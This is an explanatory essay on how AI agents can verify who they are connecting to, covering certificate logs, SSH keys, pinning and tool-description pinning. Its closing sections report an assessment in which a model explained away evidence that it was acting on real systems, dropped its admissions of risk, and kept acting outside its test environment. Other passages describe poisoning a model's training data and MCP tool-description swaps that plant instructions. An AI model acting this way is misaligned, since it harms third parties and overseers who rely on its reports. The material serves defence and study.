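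Fina had already revoked nine of the 12 certificates before the first public report, five of them within about half an hour of issuing them. It seems that somebody at Fina kept revoking these certificates while Fina kept issuing new ones without telling Cloudflare. The certainty of publication did not deter Fina, probably because nobody there thought they were doing anything that needed hiding. Logs can discourage a CA from knowingly breaking the rules, but they can't prevent careless mistakes.

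Fina was also small enough to attract little public attention. Unmitigated Risk, Hurst's blog, reports about 201 unexpired certificates from one of Fina's issuing CAs, a minute share of the web's total. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most DNS clients don't require logging. An unlogged certificate would also have worked against those clients if they trusted Fina and the attacker could intercept their traffic. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had tried such an attack.

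The registry hijacks of September 2026 are a better test of speed, because the attackers were real and browser makers were watching. The logs contained the false Google certificates, but the CAs took more than a day to revoke any of them. That is far better than the seven weeks between DigiNotar's first false certificate and public discovery, but far too slow to stop a thief who needs only a few hours, like those at KLAYswap. Publicity deters a CA that wants to stay in root stores more than it deters an attacker with no reputation to lose.

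### Does this leave trust with administrators?

Hardman objects that CT spreads trust among more administrators instead of removing it. Clients still depend on CAs, and now also on log operators, monitors, and the browser makers who decide which logs to accept. Hardman cites research that found that there are few log operators and that most are American.

All this is accurate, but CT has still made abuse harder to hide. That is the right standard for judging logs if they are, as Valsorda presents them, a way to hold a trusted third party accountable where relying on one is by far the easiest solution. A CA acting alone can no longer attack an up-to-date browser secretly, and anyone can count the certificates CAs have issued, which is how Hurst estimated the share of the web that depends on P-256 keys. Hardman also accepts that CT has made CAs more accountable. The objection is strongest for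 the owner of a small website, who doesn't know the log operators, has no say in which logs browsers accept, and may never have heard of monitoring.

### Putting the log before the certificate

Today, a CA signs a certificate and separately collects evidence that it was logged. Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), which the internet's standards body is developing, combine the two steps. The CA adds a batch of entries to a tree and signs only the root. The website's certificate is then mostly an inclusion proof.

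The original motive for MTCs was to reduce the data each connection carries. A connection today typically carries five signatures: one from the website, two in the certificate chain and two in the SCTs. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) gives 64 bytes for a P-256 signature and 3,309 bytes for one from ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum algorithm. Five signatures would grow from 320 bytes to over 16,500. According to InfoQ (2025), an up-to-date client using MTCs needs only one signature, one public key and one inclusion proof. For a batch of a million certificates, the proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, so the signature and the proof together take about 4,000 bytes.

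Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) adds that a CA can't issue an MTC without including it in a public tree. This would close the gap between an SCT's promise of a log entry and the entry itself. But each CA keeps its own log, and a dishonest CA could show different trees to different people, as a log operator can now. The design therefore uses cosigners, other organisations that also sign the root. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple will require three cosignatures. A-SIT observes that, in general, defending against split views may force clients to rely on additional parties.

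Google is also exploring whether CAs could publish lasting proof of each domain validation. Anyone could then check that the applicant had passed validation, not only that a CA had issued the certificate.

MTCs are close to public use. Chrome and Cloudflare have tested them on real traffic, backing each one with an ordinary certificate in case it failed. On 3 December 2026, Google said it expected CAs to offer them "very early next year" and that most other major browsers had announced support. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) introduces a new CA to issue them. Cloudflare has applied to four root programs and plans to start issuing in early 2027, according to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). Chrome plans to admit more CAs in the third quarter.

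Agents' tools may have to wait longer. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects websites to keep ordinary certificates for existing clients, so some sites will need up to four certificates at once. The compact kind of MTC also works only if the client already has recent roots, which a container that nobody updates won't have.

### Which of an agent's tools check the logs?

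Logging protected the major browsers in the eMudhra case, but it did not protect many of the tools that agents use.

| Client | Rejects unlogged public certificates by default? |
|---|---|
| Chrome and Edge | Yes, if the browser is reasonably up to date |
| Safari, and apps that use Apple's own TLS software | Yes |
| Firefox on a desktop computer | Yes |
| Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome that many automation tools install | Usually not |
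| curl and git | No |
| The standard libraries of Python and Node.js | No |
| Go's standard library | No, but it passes the SCTs to the program, which can check them |
| OpenSSL, a library that many other programs use for TLS | No, but a developer can turn on a check and supply a list of logs |
| Most DNS clients | No |

The fourth row matters for agents that operate a browser. Chrome's open-source code leaves this rule off, so a browser built from that code may lack a protection its developer assumes it has. Chrome itself stops enforcing the rule when its list of logs is more than about ten weeks old, because it would otherwise reject legitimate certificates that use newer logs.

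One computer can contain both kinds of client. *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (hoakley, 2026) distinguishes programs that validate certificates through macOS's security frameworks from bundled command-line tools that read a file of root certificates. An Apple notice quoted in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists curl, git, python3, ruby, perl and openssl among the tools that use the file. So an agent on a Mac can lose protection by downloading a form with curl instead of Safari.

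### Refusing an unlogged certificate

A developer could make the agent's software reject any public certificate without valid SCTs. This would mainly protect against certificates signed with a CA key that somebody has stolen or guessed, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep them out of the logs, and they would then lack valid SCTs. It would not help against a lookalike domain or a real company with the wrong name, because their certificates are logged too.

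The check needs a current list of logs, but some apps outside Chrome use CT libraries that read old versions of Google's list, which are running out of usable logs. As a last resort for apps that can't update in time, Google has offered two "mimic" logs that record nothing and whose private keys anyone can download. A website can use those keys to make SCTs that the old apps will accept, but an attacker can do the same. An app that accepts the mimics still appears to check for logging, but the check no longer protects it. In Google's *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, a discussion from January 2026, a Google engineer agreed to include the mimics in a public list so that other people can recognise their SCTs.

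Legitimate certificates can also fail SCT checks. SSLMate, a company that sells certificate monitoring, found that GoDaddy, a large CA, had submitted certificates to logs incorrectly and had to replace them. GoDaddy had also made a logging mistake with tens of thousands of other certificates in 2021. A private CA's certificates usually have no SCTs at all, so an agent that uses a company's internal systems needs an exception for that CA. The exception should cover only the CA's key and the company's own names, because a general permission to ignore missing SCTs would let the agent accept false certificates that were never logged.

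Most developers are safest sending the agent's web traffic through a current browser or another client that enforces CT. Writing a separate check makes sense only if somebody will keep its list of logs up to date.

SCTs could also help an agent decide whether a system is real. Claude Mythos 5 mistook PyPI for an imitation because it didn't recognise the CAs. Testers who build an imitation of PyPI can sign a certificate for pypi.org with their own CA, but they shouldn't be able to get SCTs for it from public logs, which accept submissions only from recognised CAs. A server that presents a logged certificate for pypi.org and proves it holds the key is almost certainly the real one. The SCTs are inside the certificate, so an agent's software could check them without looking anything up.

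### Should an agent pause at a new certificate?

A new certificate is only weak evidence of phishing. Phishers often use a name for only a few days, so their certificates tend to be new, but honest websites also renew theirs often. Most certificates now last 90 days, as Hurst notes, and automated software commonly replaces them after about 60. At that rate, about 7 in 60 honest websites, or 12%, have a certificate less than a week old on any given day.

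How useful a warning is depends on how many honest sites trigger it. If a share *p* of unfamiliar sites are scams, and the sign appears on a share *s* of scams and a share *h* of honest sites, then

share of warnings that concern a scam = ps / (ps + (1 − p)h)

The table assumes, for illustration, that 1% of unfamiliar sites are scams and that 80% of scams show the sign. In the row for seven-day certificates, every site shows it. The renewal times for shorter certificates come from Ristić.

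| Sign | Honest sites that show it | Share of warnings that concern a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate under a week old (90-day certificates, renewed after 60) | 12% | 6% |
| The same (47-day certificates, renewed after 30) | 23% | 3% |
| The same (7-day certificates, renewed after 4) | 100% | 1% |
| Name first appeared in the logs within the past week | 0.5% (assumed) | 62% |

Certificate age is already a weak sign and will soon be useless, because lifetimes are still falling. Apple plans to cap Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) at seven days.

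The age of the name is more promising, because a company renews its certificates often but rarely starts using a new domain. An agent can look up when a domain was registered, or ask a monitoring service for the date of its earliest certificate. Neither date is entirely reliable. The monitors in Li and colleagues' study missed some certificates, and a wildcard certificate doesn't list the individual names it covers. A scam page on a large hosting company's domain will also seem as old as the domain.

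Some dangerous names are old, as polyfill.io was when it changed hands. The names in September's registry hijacks weren't new either, so an agent that checked only age would have trusted them. Their log history contained a clue, because Google normally uses its own CA and the false certificates came from others. An agent could pause when a name's CA changes, though many honest owners also switch CAs.

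It is better for an agent to ask its principal about a new name than to refuse to act on it. If the supplier's domain is five days old, the agent could stop before downloading the form and ask the bookkeeper to confirm the address by phone, using a number from an earlier invoice. The call would delay a genuine new business by a few minutes, and the bookkeeper would find out whether the supplier had moved to a new domain.

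## Remembering a key from the first meeting: SSH and pinning

Once the bookkeeper has confirmed the supplier's address by phone, the agent's software could save the server's public key and compare it on every later visit. A match would show continuity, meaning that the agent has reached the same party as before. Because of the phone call, it would also show identity, meaning that this is the party the bookkeeper meant. Without the call, a match would show only continuity, and the party might not be the supplier.

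Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for logging in to remote computers and moving files between them, has relied on continuity since 1995. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) cites a count of nearly 21 million SSH services on the internet in May 2022.

### How an SSH client learns a key

Suppose the supplier also runs a file server, files.example.com, to which the bookkeeper uploads invoices.

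1. The bookkeeper's SSH client connects, and the server sends its public key, called a host key, and proves that it has the private one.
2. The client looks up files.example.com in known_hosts, a text file on the bookkeeper's computer that lists server names and their keys.
3. If it finds no entry, it displays the key's fingerprint (a short hash of the key) and asks whether to continue. The bookkeeper should now compare the fingerprint with a copy from the server's administrator, obtained by phone for example.
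4. If the bookkeeper answers yes, the client adds the name and key to known_hosts.
5. At every later connection, the client compares the server's key with the saved one and continues silently if they match.
6. If they differ, the client prints a large warning that "someone is doing something nasty", or that the key may simply have changed, and refuses to connect.

Engineers call this trust on first use (TOFU). An attacker who controls the network during step 3 can send their own key, and if the bookkeeper accepts it, the client saves it under the supplier's name. The attacker can then forward the traffic to the real server so that nothing seems wrong. When the client next connects by a route the attacker doesn't control, the real server's key won't match the saved one, and the client will warn about the real server.

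A first contact can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Why Key Fingerprints are Important*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis recalls typing "soruceforge" instead of "sourceforge" and accepting the key of the machine that answered. His SSH client saved the key, and the machine asked for a password. On any later visit to the misspelled address, SSH would have matched the wrong machine to its saved key and accepted it.

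### Why it spread without an authority

Tatu Ylonen released SSH in July 1995, after someone had collected passwords on his university's network in Finland. Common remote-login programs such as telnet sent passwords unencrypted. *SSH* (Ylonen, 1996) explains that the client normally accepted and stored unknown keys because no public infrastructure existed to validate them. Administrators could install the program on most Unix machines with a few commands, without registering with anyone. By March 1996, thousands of sites in at least 50 countries used it.

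Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, defend accepting a server's key unchecked on the first connection. An attacker who can alter traffic can exploit that connection, but encryption still protects it from one who only listens, and a safer design doesn't improve security if nobody uses it. They expected the practice to last until a general key infrastructure emerged. Ylonen (2019), in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, observes that such an infrastructure really exists only for web servers, and judges that trust on first use (TOFU) works well in small, stable environments but offers little security in large, changing ones.

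The original argument for remembering a key from the first meeting was strong when the alternative was telnet. It is weaker for an agent on the web, where certificate authorities already check who controls a name, so remembering a key makes sense only in addition to the certificate check.

### Do people compare fingerprints?

*Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) answers its title question with a one-word abstract, "No." Gutmann wanted to test whether people would notice a forged fingerprint that resembled the real one, and approached two organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. To get a baseline, he asked the support staff how many users had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not recall a case from the past several years or find a record of one. Gutmann saw no point in running the experiment, because the baseline was already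 zero.

This evidence comes from staff memory and records at two organisations, and some users may have checked a key without contacting support. But if even 1% of users had asked, staff would have received dozens of enquiries and would probably have remembered some.

People do much better when a researcher asks them to compare fingerprints. In a 2016 study of 1,047 people, Dechand and colleagues found that participants missed about 10% of near-matching forgeries when the fingerprints were in hexadecimal digits, and about 3% when software had turned them into sentences. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) tested numeric fingerprints of three lengths, similar to those in the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp. Participants rarely rejected a matching pair, but they accepted more forgeries when the fingerprints were longer. Longer fingerprints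 are harder to forge, but people lose some of that benefit by comparing them less accurately.

Such studies probably overstate how alert people are. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (2021) kept attacks rare to avoid putting participants on guard, but two of every 20 comparisons were still attacks, whereas an SSH user may go for years without encountering one.

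Gutmann also describes attack tools that exploit these habits. One generates keys until it finds one whose fingerprint looks close enough to the real one. Another avoids the changed-key alarm by offering a different version of the protocol, for which the client has no saved key, so the user sees only the milder prompt about a new server.

An agent's software can compare two fingerprints without error, so the laboratory error rates matter little for agents. The software still needs a trusted copy of the fingerprint to compare against, and few people seem to have obtained one.

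Frequent false alarms also make the changed-key warning hard to take seriously. Ylonen estimates that an organisation with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 a day, typically with new keys. If each reinstallation caused one alarm and an attacker intercepted one connection a day, only one alarm in 2,001 would be real.

### GitHub changes its key

In March 2023 GitHub discovered that the private half of its RSA SSH host key had briefly been exposed in a public repository. GitHub replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had abused the old one (*We updated our RSA SSH host key*, 2023).

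Clients that had saved the old key refused to connect and showed the same warning they would have shown for an impostor. The Perl developer Dave Mitchell asked on a mailing list whether GitHub had changed its key or this was an attack, and Mottram (2023), in *Re*, replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. With no one present to make such inquiries, automated jobs failed. Johnson (2023), in *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, passed the news on to users of a laboratory control system, and somebody in the discussion reported over 100 emails about failed jobs.

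A client with the old key raised the alarm and rejected the connection when it reached the real GitHub, but it would have accepted an impostor who had copied the leaked key. Entries in known_hosts don't expire, and GitHub had no way to cancel them on its users' computers.

GitHub told users to delete the old key and add the new one. If a user or an agent only deletes the old key and reconnects, the client treats the server as new, and whoever answers can supply the next key. So GitHub also published the new key, its fingerprint, and a command that downloads its current keys over HTTPS. Users who followed these instructions were relying on CAs, which SSH was designed to do without. An agent could make the same check after an alarm and replace the saved key only if the new one appears on the official HTTPS page, so an attacker would have to defeat both SSH and HTTPS.

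Users also need to hear about a change by some other route. Aalto Scientific Computing's *Triton v3 SSH host key warnings* advises users of a university computing cluster to ask first whether the server should have changed. An agent can answer that only if it can check a notice that an attacker on the network couldn't have written.

Planned key changes can go more smoothly. OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, lets a server announce replacement keys while clients still trust the old one, according to Arch Linux's online copy of the OpenSSH manual. This doesn't help if the old key has leaked, because a thief could use it to announce replacements too.

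### Certificates, DNS records and distant observers

An organisation can avoid the first-contact question and most false alarms by running its own CA for SSH. The CA signs each server's host key, and every client stores only the CA's public key. A reinstalled server gets a new certificate, so its users see no warning. Ylonen reports that several financial institutions have done this successfully, but some organisations found the management tools too expensive. OpenSSH's own certificate format had seen little use by 2019. The approach suits a company's internal servers better than the bookkeeper's errand, because the bookkeeper would first have to get the supplier's CA key from a trustworthy source.

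A server's owner can also publish the key's fingerprint in DNS, in an SSHFP record, and protect it with DNSSEC signatures. The client can then check the first key automatically. Neef and Wisiol searched a million popular domains for these records and found them at 105 of the roughly 953,000 that answered. Only 28 domains had both a matching fingerprint and DNSSEC. Many domains have no public SSH server, so adoption among SSH servers must be higher than these numbers suggest. OpenSSH has supported the records for nearly 20 years but leaves the check off by default.

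Warning owners about mistakes helps only a little. In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer notified 518 German domain owners whose records didn't match their servers or lacked DNSSEC, and 27% fixed the problem.

In 2008 Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, in *Perspectives*, proposed a system that required no work from the server's owner. Servers called notaries, in different parts of the internet, regularly connect to SSH and web servers and record the keys they see. When a client meets an unknown or changed key, it asks several notaries for their records. A key *K* has a "quorum duration" of *d* at time *t* if

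for every time t′ from t − d to t, at least q of the n notaries saw K

The client chooses *q* and *d*. One example policy requires three-quarters of the notaries to have seen the key for more than a day.

An attacker on the bookkeeper's Wi-Fi can't intercept the notaries' connections, which reach the supplier's server by other routes. An attacker close to the server can intercept all of them, and then the required duration is the client's only protection, which works if the attack lasts less than *d*. The same requirement delays legitimate key changes. GitHub's new key would have passed the agreement test as soon as the notaries checked again, but it would have failed the one-day test until 25 March. An agent could treat such a key as probably genuine and ask its principal before sending anything confidential.

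The researchers used a modified SSH client at their university for nearly a year. As of 2019, Ylonen had not encountered a deployment elsewhere. CAs have since adopted a similar idea, testing control of a domain from several places before they issue a certificate, but a notary can also help a client that has no certificate to rely on.

### Websites locked out by their own pins

Under trust on first use (TOFU), a client accepts the first key it receives for a name. Pinning means recording in advance which keys are acceptable for that name. Chrome's built-in pins for Google's websites exposed the DigiNotar interception in 2011, but Google could not practically build in pins for every website. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), which three Google engineers standardised in April 2015, let websites set their own pins.

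A website using HPKP sent the browser hashes of at least two public keys and told it how long to remember them. One key had to be in the site's current certificate chain, and another had to be a backup outside it. Until the period ended, the browser rejected any chain for that site that contained none of the pinned keys, even if a recognised CA had signed it. Someone with a false certificate from another CA could no longer impersonate the site to returning visitors. First-time visitors had no pins yet, so HPKP still relied on trust on first use.

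Pinning also blocked a site's real owner if the owner switched to a key that browsers hadn't pinned. In October 2016 the web-design site Smashing Magazine changed its certificate and locked out returning readers whose browsers had pinned the old keys. A website can't fix this by sending new pins, because the browser ends the connection before it reads them. The owner has to use one of the pinned keys or wait until the pins expire.

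An attacker who briefly controlled a domain, as the registry hijackers did in September 2026, could also have pinned their own keys in visitors' browsers. Once the real owner recovered the domain, those visitors would have been unable to reach it.

Few site owners accepted these risks. A count in August 2016 found HPKP on fewer than 400 of the million most popular websites. Google announced in October 2017 that it would withdraw the feature, Chrome removed it in January 2019, and Firefox turned it off a year later. Google recommended Certificate Transparency instead, which exposes false certificates without letting a site lock out its own visitors.

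SSH has the same problem, but its users can get past it by deleting one line from known_hosts. Browsers deliberately offered no easy way past an HPKP error, because people often click through browser warnings.

An agent that pinned the keys of ordinary websites would get too many alarms. Suppose the bookkeeper has 50 suppliers, and each supplier's site gets a new certificate with a new key every 30 days. The agent would see about 600 key changes a year, nearly all of them harmless. For most suppliers, its software should save the confirmed domain name and let the CAs vouch for the key. Pinning the key makes more sense for a few important connections, such as a bank's payment service, if the operator announces changes in advance and supplies a backup key.

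### The cost of forgetting

Many agents run in containers that their operators delete after each task, along with any saved keys. Some agents last only minutes. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), for example, describes a protocol that includes sub-agents created for a single task, whose identifiers are public keys. An agent that starts without saved keys treats every server as new.

The risk of interception grows with each first contact, just as the risk that at least one CA fails grows with each CA trusted. If each first contact independently has a chance *p* of being intercepted, the chance of at least one interception in *k* first contacts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

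The table assumes that *p* is 0.1%, and that a company's agents contact one server 1,000 times.

| Where the key is saved | First contacts | Chance that an attacker intercepts at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, because each agent starts afresh | 1,000 | 63% |
| In each of 200 agents, which make five contacts each | 200 | 18% |
| In one agent or one shared store | 1 | 0.1% |
| In a list that the operator checked in advance | 0 | None at first contact |

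As with CA failures, the chance of at least one interception is lower if interceptions cluster, for example because all the containers run in one data centre, but each attack then affects more agents. Remembering keys helps only when an agent contacts the same server again. If the 1,000 contacts are with 1,000 different servers, an agent that remembers every key still has a 63% chance of at least one interception.

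An agent that remembers keys can store an attacker's key at the first meeting and then accept the attacker on every later visit. It will probably find out once the attacker stops intercepting, because the real server's key will not match the stored one. An agent that starts afresh each time has no stored key to compare, so it may never discover that it sent an invoice to an impostor.

OpenSSH lets a developer choose how the client responds:

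| Setting | Unknown key | Changed key |
|---|---|---|
| ask (the default) | Asks the user | Refuses |
| accept-new | Saves it and connects | Refuses |
| yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| no | Saves it and connects | Connects, with some restrictions |

An unattended agent usually has nobody to answer SSH's default prompt, which tempts developers to choose "no". The "accept-new" setting is better if known_hosts survives between tasks. In a container that starts empty, it adds almost no protection because there is no saved key to compare with the server's. For servers that the principal already knows, the safest choice is "yes" with a list of keys that somebody has checked.

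### Who should hold the memory?

Notes that a language model keeps between tasks are a poor place to store keys. Text from a hostile website could lead the model to change an entry, or the model could explain away a mismatch, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it decided that PyPI was an imitation. Ordinary software outside the model should store the list of keys, compare each key it receives with the stored one, and block the connection if they differ. The agent could propose new entries but shouldn't be able to replace existing ones.

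An operator could build the list into the container. This removes the first contact, but the list goes stale like a packaged root store. Every container with GitHub's old key would have failed on 24 March 2023. A store that containers read at startup is easier to correct, but it is also a more valuable target, since one false entry would mislead every agent that uses it.

Even an accurate known_hosts file can help an intruder, because it shows where its owner logs in. *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, a mid-2000s study by Schechter and colleagues, collected data on these files from 2,477 accounts on 173 machines. It reports that attackers had used such files to get from one machine to the next. Several SSH programs can now store hashes of the server names instead. Ylonen notes that this makes the files harder to manage automatically.

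The principal should decide which party each entry refers to. An AI company that runs agents for thousands of customers could see that a key hasn't changed for years and share this, as a notary does. But it can't know which of two similarly named companies the bookkeeper has a contract with. The AI company could therefore store the keys, while the bookkeeper confirms each supplier once and approves any change.

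### Tools that change after approval

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A tool's server sends the agent the tool's name, a description and a list of accepted inputs, and the model reads the description to decide how to use the tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned that a server could supply a harmless description, wait for the user's approval, and then replace the description with malicious instructions.

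Suppose the bookkeeper approves a tool that looks up company registration numbers. A month later its description contains a new sentence, which tells the model to include the supplier's bank details with every request. The tool has the same name and its server has a valid certificate, so neither would reveal the change. The agent's software can detect it by saving a hash at the time of approval:

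pin = Hash(name ‖ description ‖ inputs)

It recomputes the hash before each use and asks for new approval if the result differs. It should save the server's address with the pin, so that the approval doesn't carry over to a tool of the same name at another address.

In August 2025 the security company Check Point reported that Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, had lacked such a check. Cursor had tied approval to the name of an MCP configuration entry, so someone with access to a shared project could get a harmless command approved and later substitute a malicious one, which Cursor would run without asking again. By the time of the report, Cursor's developers had changed the program to require new approval after any modification.

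A changed description is easier to judge than a changed key. The software can show the bookkeeper the new sentence, whereas a new fingerprint is a meaningless string. The agent's own model shouldn't judge the change, because the new text may contain instructions meant to influence it.

The pin covers only what the server discloses about the tool. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had begun copying every message to an outside address in version 1.0.16, after 15 clean versions. The author could do this without changing the tool's description. Users could have avoided the change by pinning the package itself, with a hash of the version they had reviewed. This doesn't work for a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the operator can replace the code without sending the agent a new file to check.

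## Whether evidence of identity changes what people and agents do

A certificate, a log entry or a saved key protects the bookkeeper only if it affects what the agent does next. This takes four steps. First, the agent's software must ask for the evidence and check it. Second, whoever decides what to do must read the evidence correctly. Third, the reading must change their belief about who is at the other end. Fourth, the changed belief must change the action. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the evidence would change the action in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases.

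Better certificates and logs mostly improve the evidence of identity that is available. Studies of people, programmers and AI models suggest that many of the problems arise later, when they have to act on that evidence.

### People and certificate warnings

In 2007 the security researcher Stuart Schechter and three colleagues watched 67 bank customers do tasks on a bank's website as they removed its security features. First they took away the signs of an encrypted connection, such as the padlock, and nobody withheld a password. Then they removed a picture each customer had chosen earlier, which the bank displayed at login as proof that the site was genuine. Of the 25 customers using their own accounts, 23 logged in without it. Finally they showed a full-page warning about the site's certificate, and 30 of 57 people logged in anyway.

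Unlike a missing padlock, a warning page that covers the whole screen can't be overlooked, so the 30 people who ignored it either didn't understand it, didn't believe it or didn't care. Customers with their own money at stake were more careful, and only 8 of 22 ignored the warning. Studies in which people role-play with an invented account therefore probably exaggerate how careless people are.

Sunshine and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2009) compared five certificate warnings. They showed each one to 20 people, who had to check a bank balance and look up a book in a library catalogue.

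| Warning | Ignored it at the bank | Ignored it at the library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| New design on one page | 45% | 80% |
| New design that first asked what kind of site the user wanted | 60% | 95% |

Firefox 3 demanded several extra clicks, so its lower rates may reflect effort more than understanding. People who saw the one-page design, however, were much more cautious at the bank than at the library, which is sensible because an impostor can't do much with a search for a book.

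Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied real browsing rather than laboratory behavior, recording more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through only 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning, so people do respond to some warnings. The data couldn't show how many of the clicks were mistakes, because browsers usually can't detect whether a certificate error comes from an attack.

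Felt and colleagues at Google (2015) redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that users would understand it and heed it. The new page had a bright button for going back and put the option to proceed behind a small link. The redesign raised the share of users who turned back from about a third to about 60%, but surveys showed that most people still didn't understand the threat.

### Why ignoring a warning can be reasonable

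Certificate checks fail for many harmless reasons. Acer and colleagues at Google (2017) examined more than 300 million certificate errors in Chrome and traced over half of them to problems on the user's computer or network, such as a clock set to the wrong date.

The arithmetic for warnings about new certificates applies here too. Suppose that every attack raises an alarm, that one connection in a million is under attack, and that 1% of honest connections raise a false alarm. A million connections then produce one real alarm and about 10,000 false ones, so a user who ignores every alarm will be right about 9,999 times out of 10,000. If each warning takes ten seconds to consider, people consider warnings for about 28 hours for each attack they could stop. In 2009 Cormac Herley of Microsoft made this kind of argument about security advice in general, and concluded that users who reject the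 advice often behave rationally.

The inputs are illustrative, but with inputs like these, clearer wording can't do much by itself, because even a user who understands the warning perfectly should think an attack unlikely. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.01%, one alarm in 101 would be real, and if it fell to one in a million, half would be. Malware and phishing warnings come from lists of known bad sites and are seldom wrong, which may be one reason people obey them, though their design also differs.

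Suppose a company's agents make a million connections a day, 1% of those connections raise an alarm, and the agents refer every alarm to one person. That person will get 10,000 questions a day and will soon approve them without reading them.

### Programmers who switch the check off

A programmer can turn off a program's identity checks for everyone who later uses it, often with one setting. Georgiev and colleagues (2012) tested non-browser software and found broken certificate checks in payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal, the checkout software of several online shops, and a mobile banking app.

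Some of these programmers had tried to turn the check on. The download library curl had a setting for checking names: 0 meant no check, 1 meant only that the certificate had to contain some name, and 2 meant that the name had to match. These programmers set it to "true", which PHP converts to 1. Their programs therefore accepted a valid certificate for any domain, so an attacker could have impersonated a server using a certificate for the attacker's own domain. Nothing looked wrong in ordinary use, because connections to legitimate servers still worked.

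Others disabled the check on purpose, typically to connect to a test server that had no proper certificate. Fahl and colleagues (2012) examined 13,500 free Android apps and found 1,074 with code that accepted every certificate or every name. They attacked 100 of the apps by hand and could intercept the connections of 41.

AI models learned to program partly from code like this. Mousavi and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 48 tasks that used five Java security libraries, one of which handles TLS, and found misuse in about 70% of the programs. That figure covers all kinds of misuse across the five libraries, so the rate for certificate checks could be quite different, and the model is several generations old. An attacker can also cause the fault deliberately, as Yan and colleagues showed in *CodeBreaker* (2024) by planting examples in a model's training data that led it to suggest code with certificate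 validation turned off.

The risk is greater when an agent both writes the code and runs it. If a download fails because of a bad certificate, the agent can make it succeed by adding one option to the command, then finish its task. The bookkeeper may never learn that a check failed.

### A model that explained the evidence away

AI models can also have good evidence and act against it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tests where this failure occurs, using the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during exercises.

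Claude Mythos 5 took PyPI's unfamiliar certificate authorities as signs of a simulation. According to Anthropic's July account, it also treated the machines' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

To test whether the model could judge the evidence better, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each of the run's tool outputs (the text that programs had returned to the model) without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three cases (1%). It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

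The comparison is a little unfair to the model in the run, which had a legitimate reason to start out doubtful because its prompt described its environment as a simulation with no internet access. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to appear on a real system as in a simulation. Ten independent outputs would multiply the odds of a real system by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and bring them to about even. Actual outputs aren't independent, since a good enough replica would fake them all, but a prior belief should still weaken as contrary evidence builds up.

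Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems as it continued its task. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. The model acknowledged it in about 88% of answers shortly after committing to upload the package, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package around action 1,400. It admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read the reply (27% of answers against 13%). When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

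Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also examined the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, which try to translate that activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's output explicitly described its environment as simulated, one tool found signs that the model internally represented it as real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. The falling rate of admissions is better evidence, though it also depends on what the model wrote about itself.

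### When belief changes and behaviour doesn't

The researchers then edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding details such as genuine certificate information. These edits led the model to write that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same share as before. In one replay it wrote that the index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

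Only explicit evidence stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. When a line in the output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never used that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

After its assigned target had shut down, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 spent about 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It compared the fingerprint of a certificate authority in its root store with the publicly known one and correctly found that they matched exactly. It still concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

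A matching fingerprint alone proves little, because anyone building a replica can copy a certificate authority's certificate. But the model also saw genuine certificates from well-known providers, and making new ones would take the authority's private key. The model would have done better to work out what building a replica would require than to collect more clues.

Some of its clues were puzzling, such as a few implausibly fast replies and the absence of a well-known public storage folder. Even fresh instances found the evidence mixed, judging 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system. The model in the run judged 31% to be signs of a real system, 38% to be signs of a simulation and 24% to be ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of attempts.

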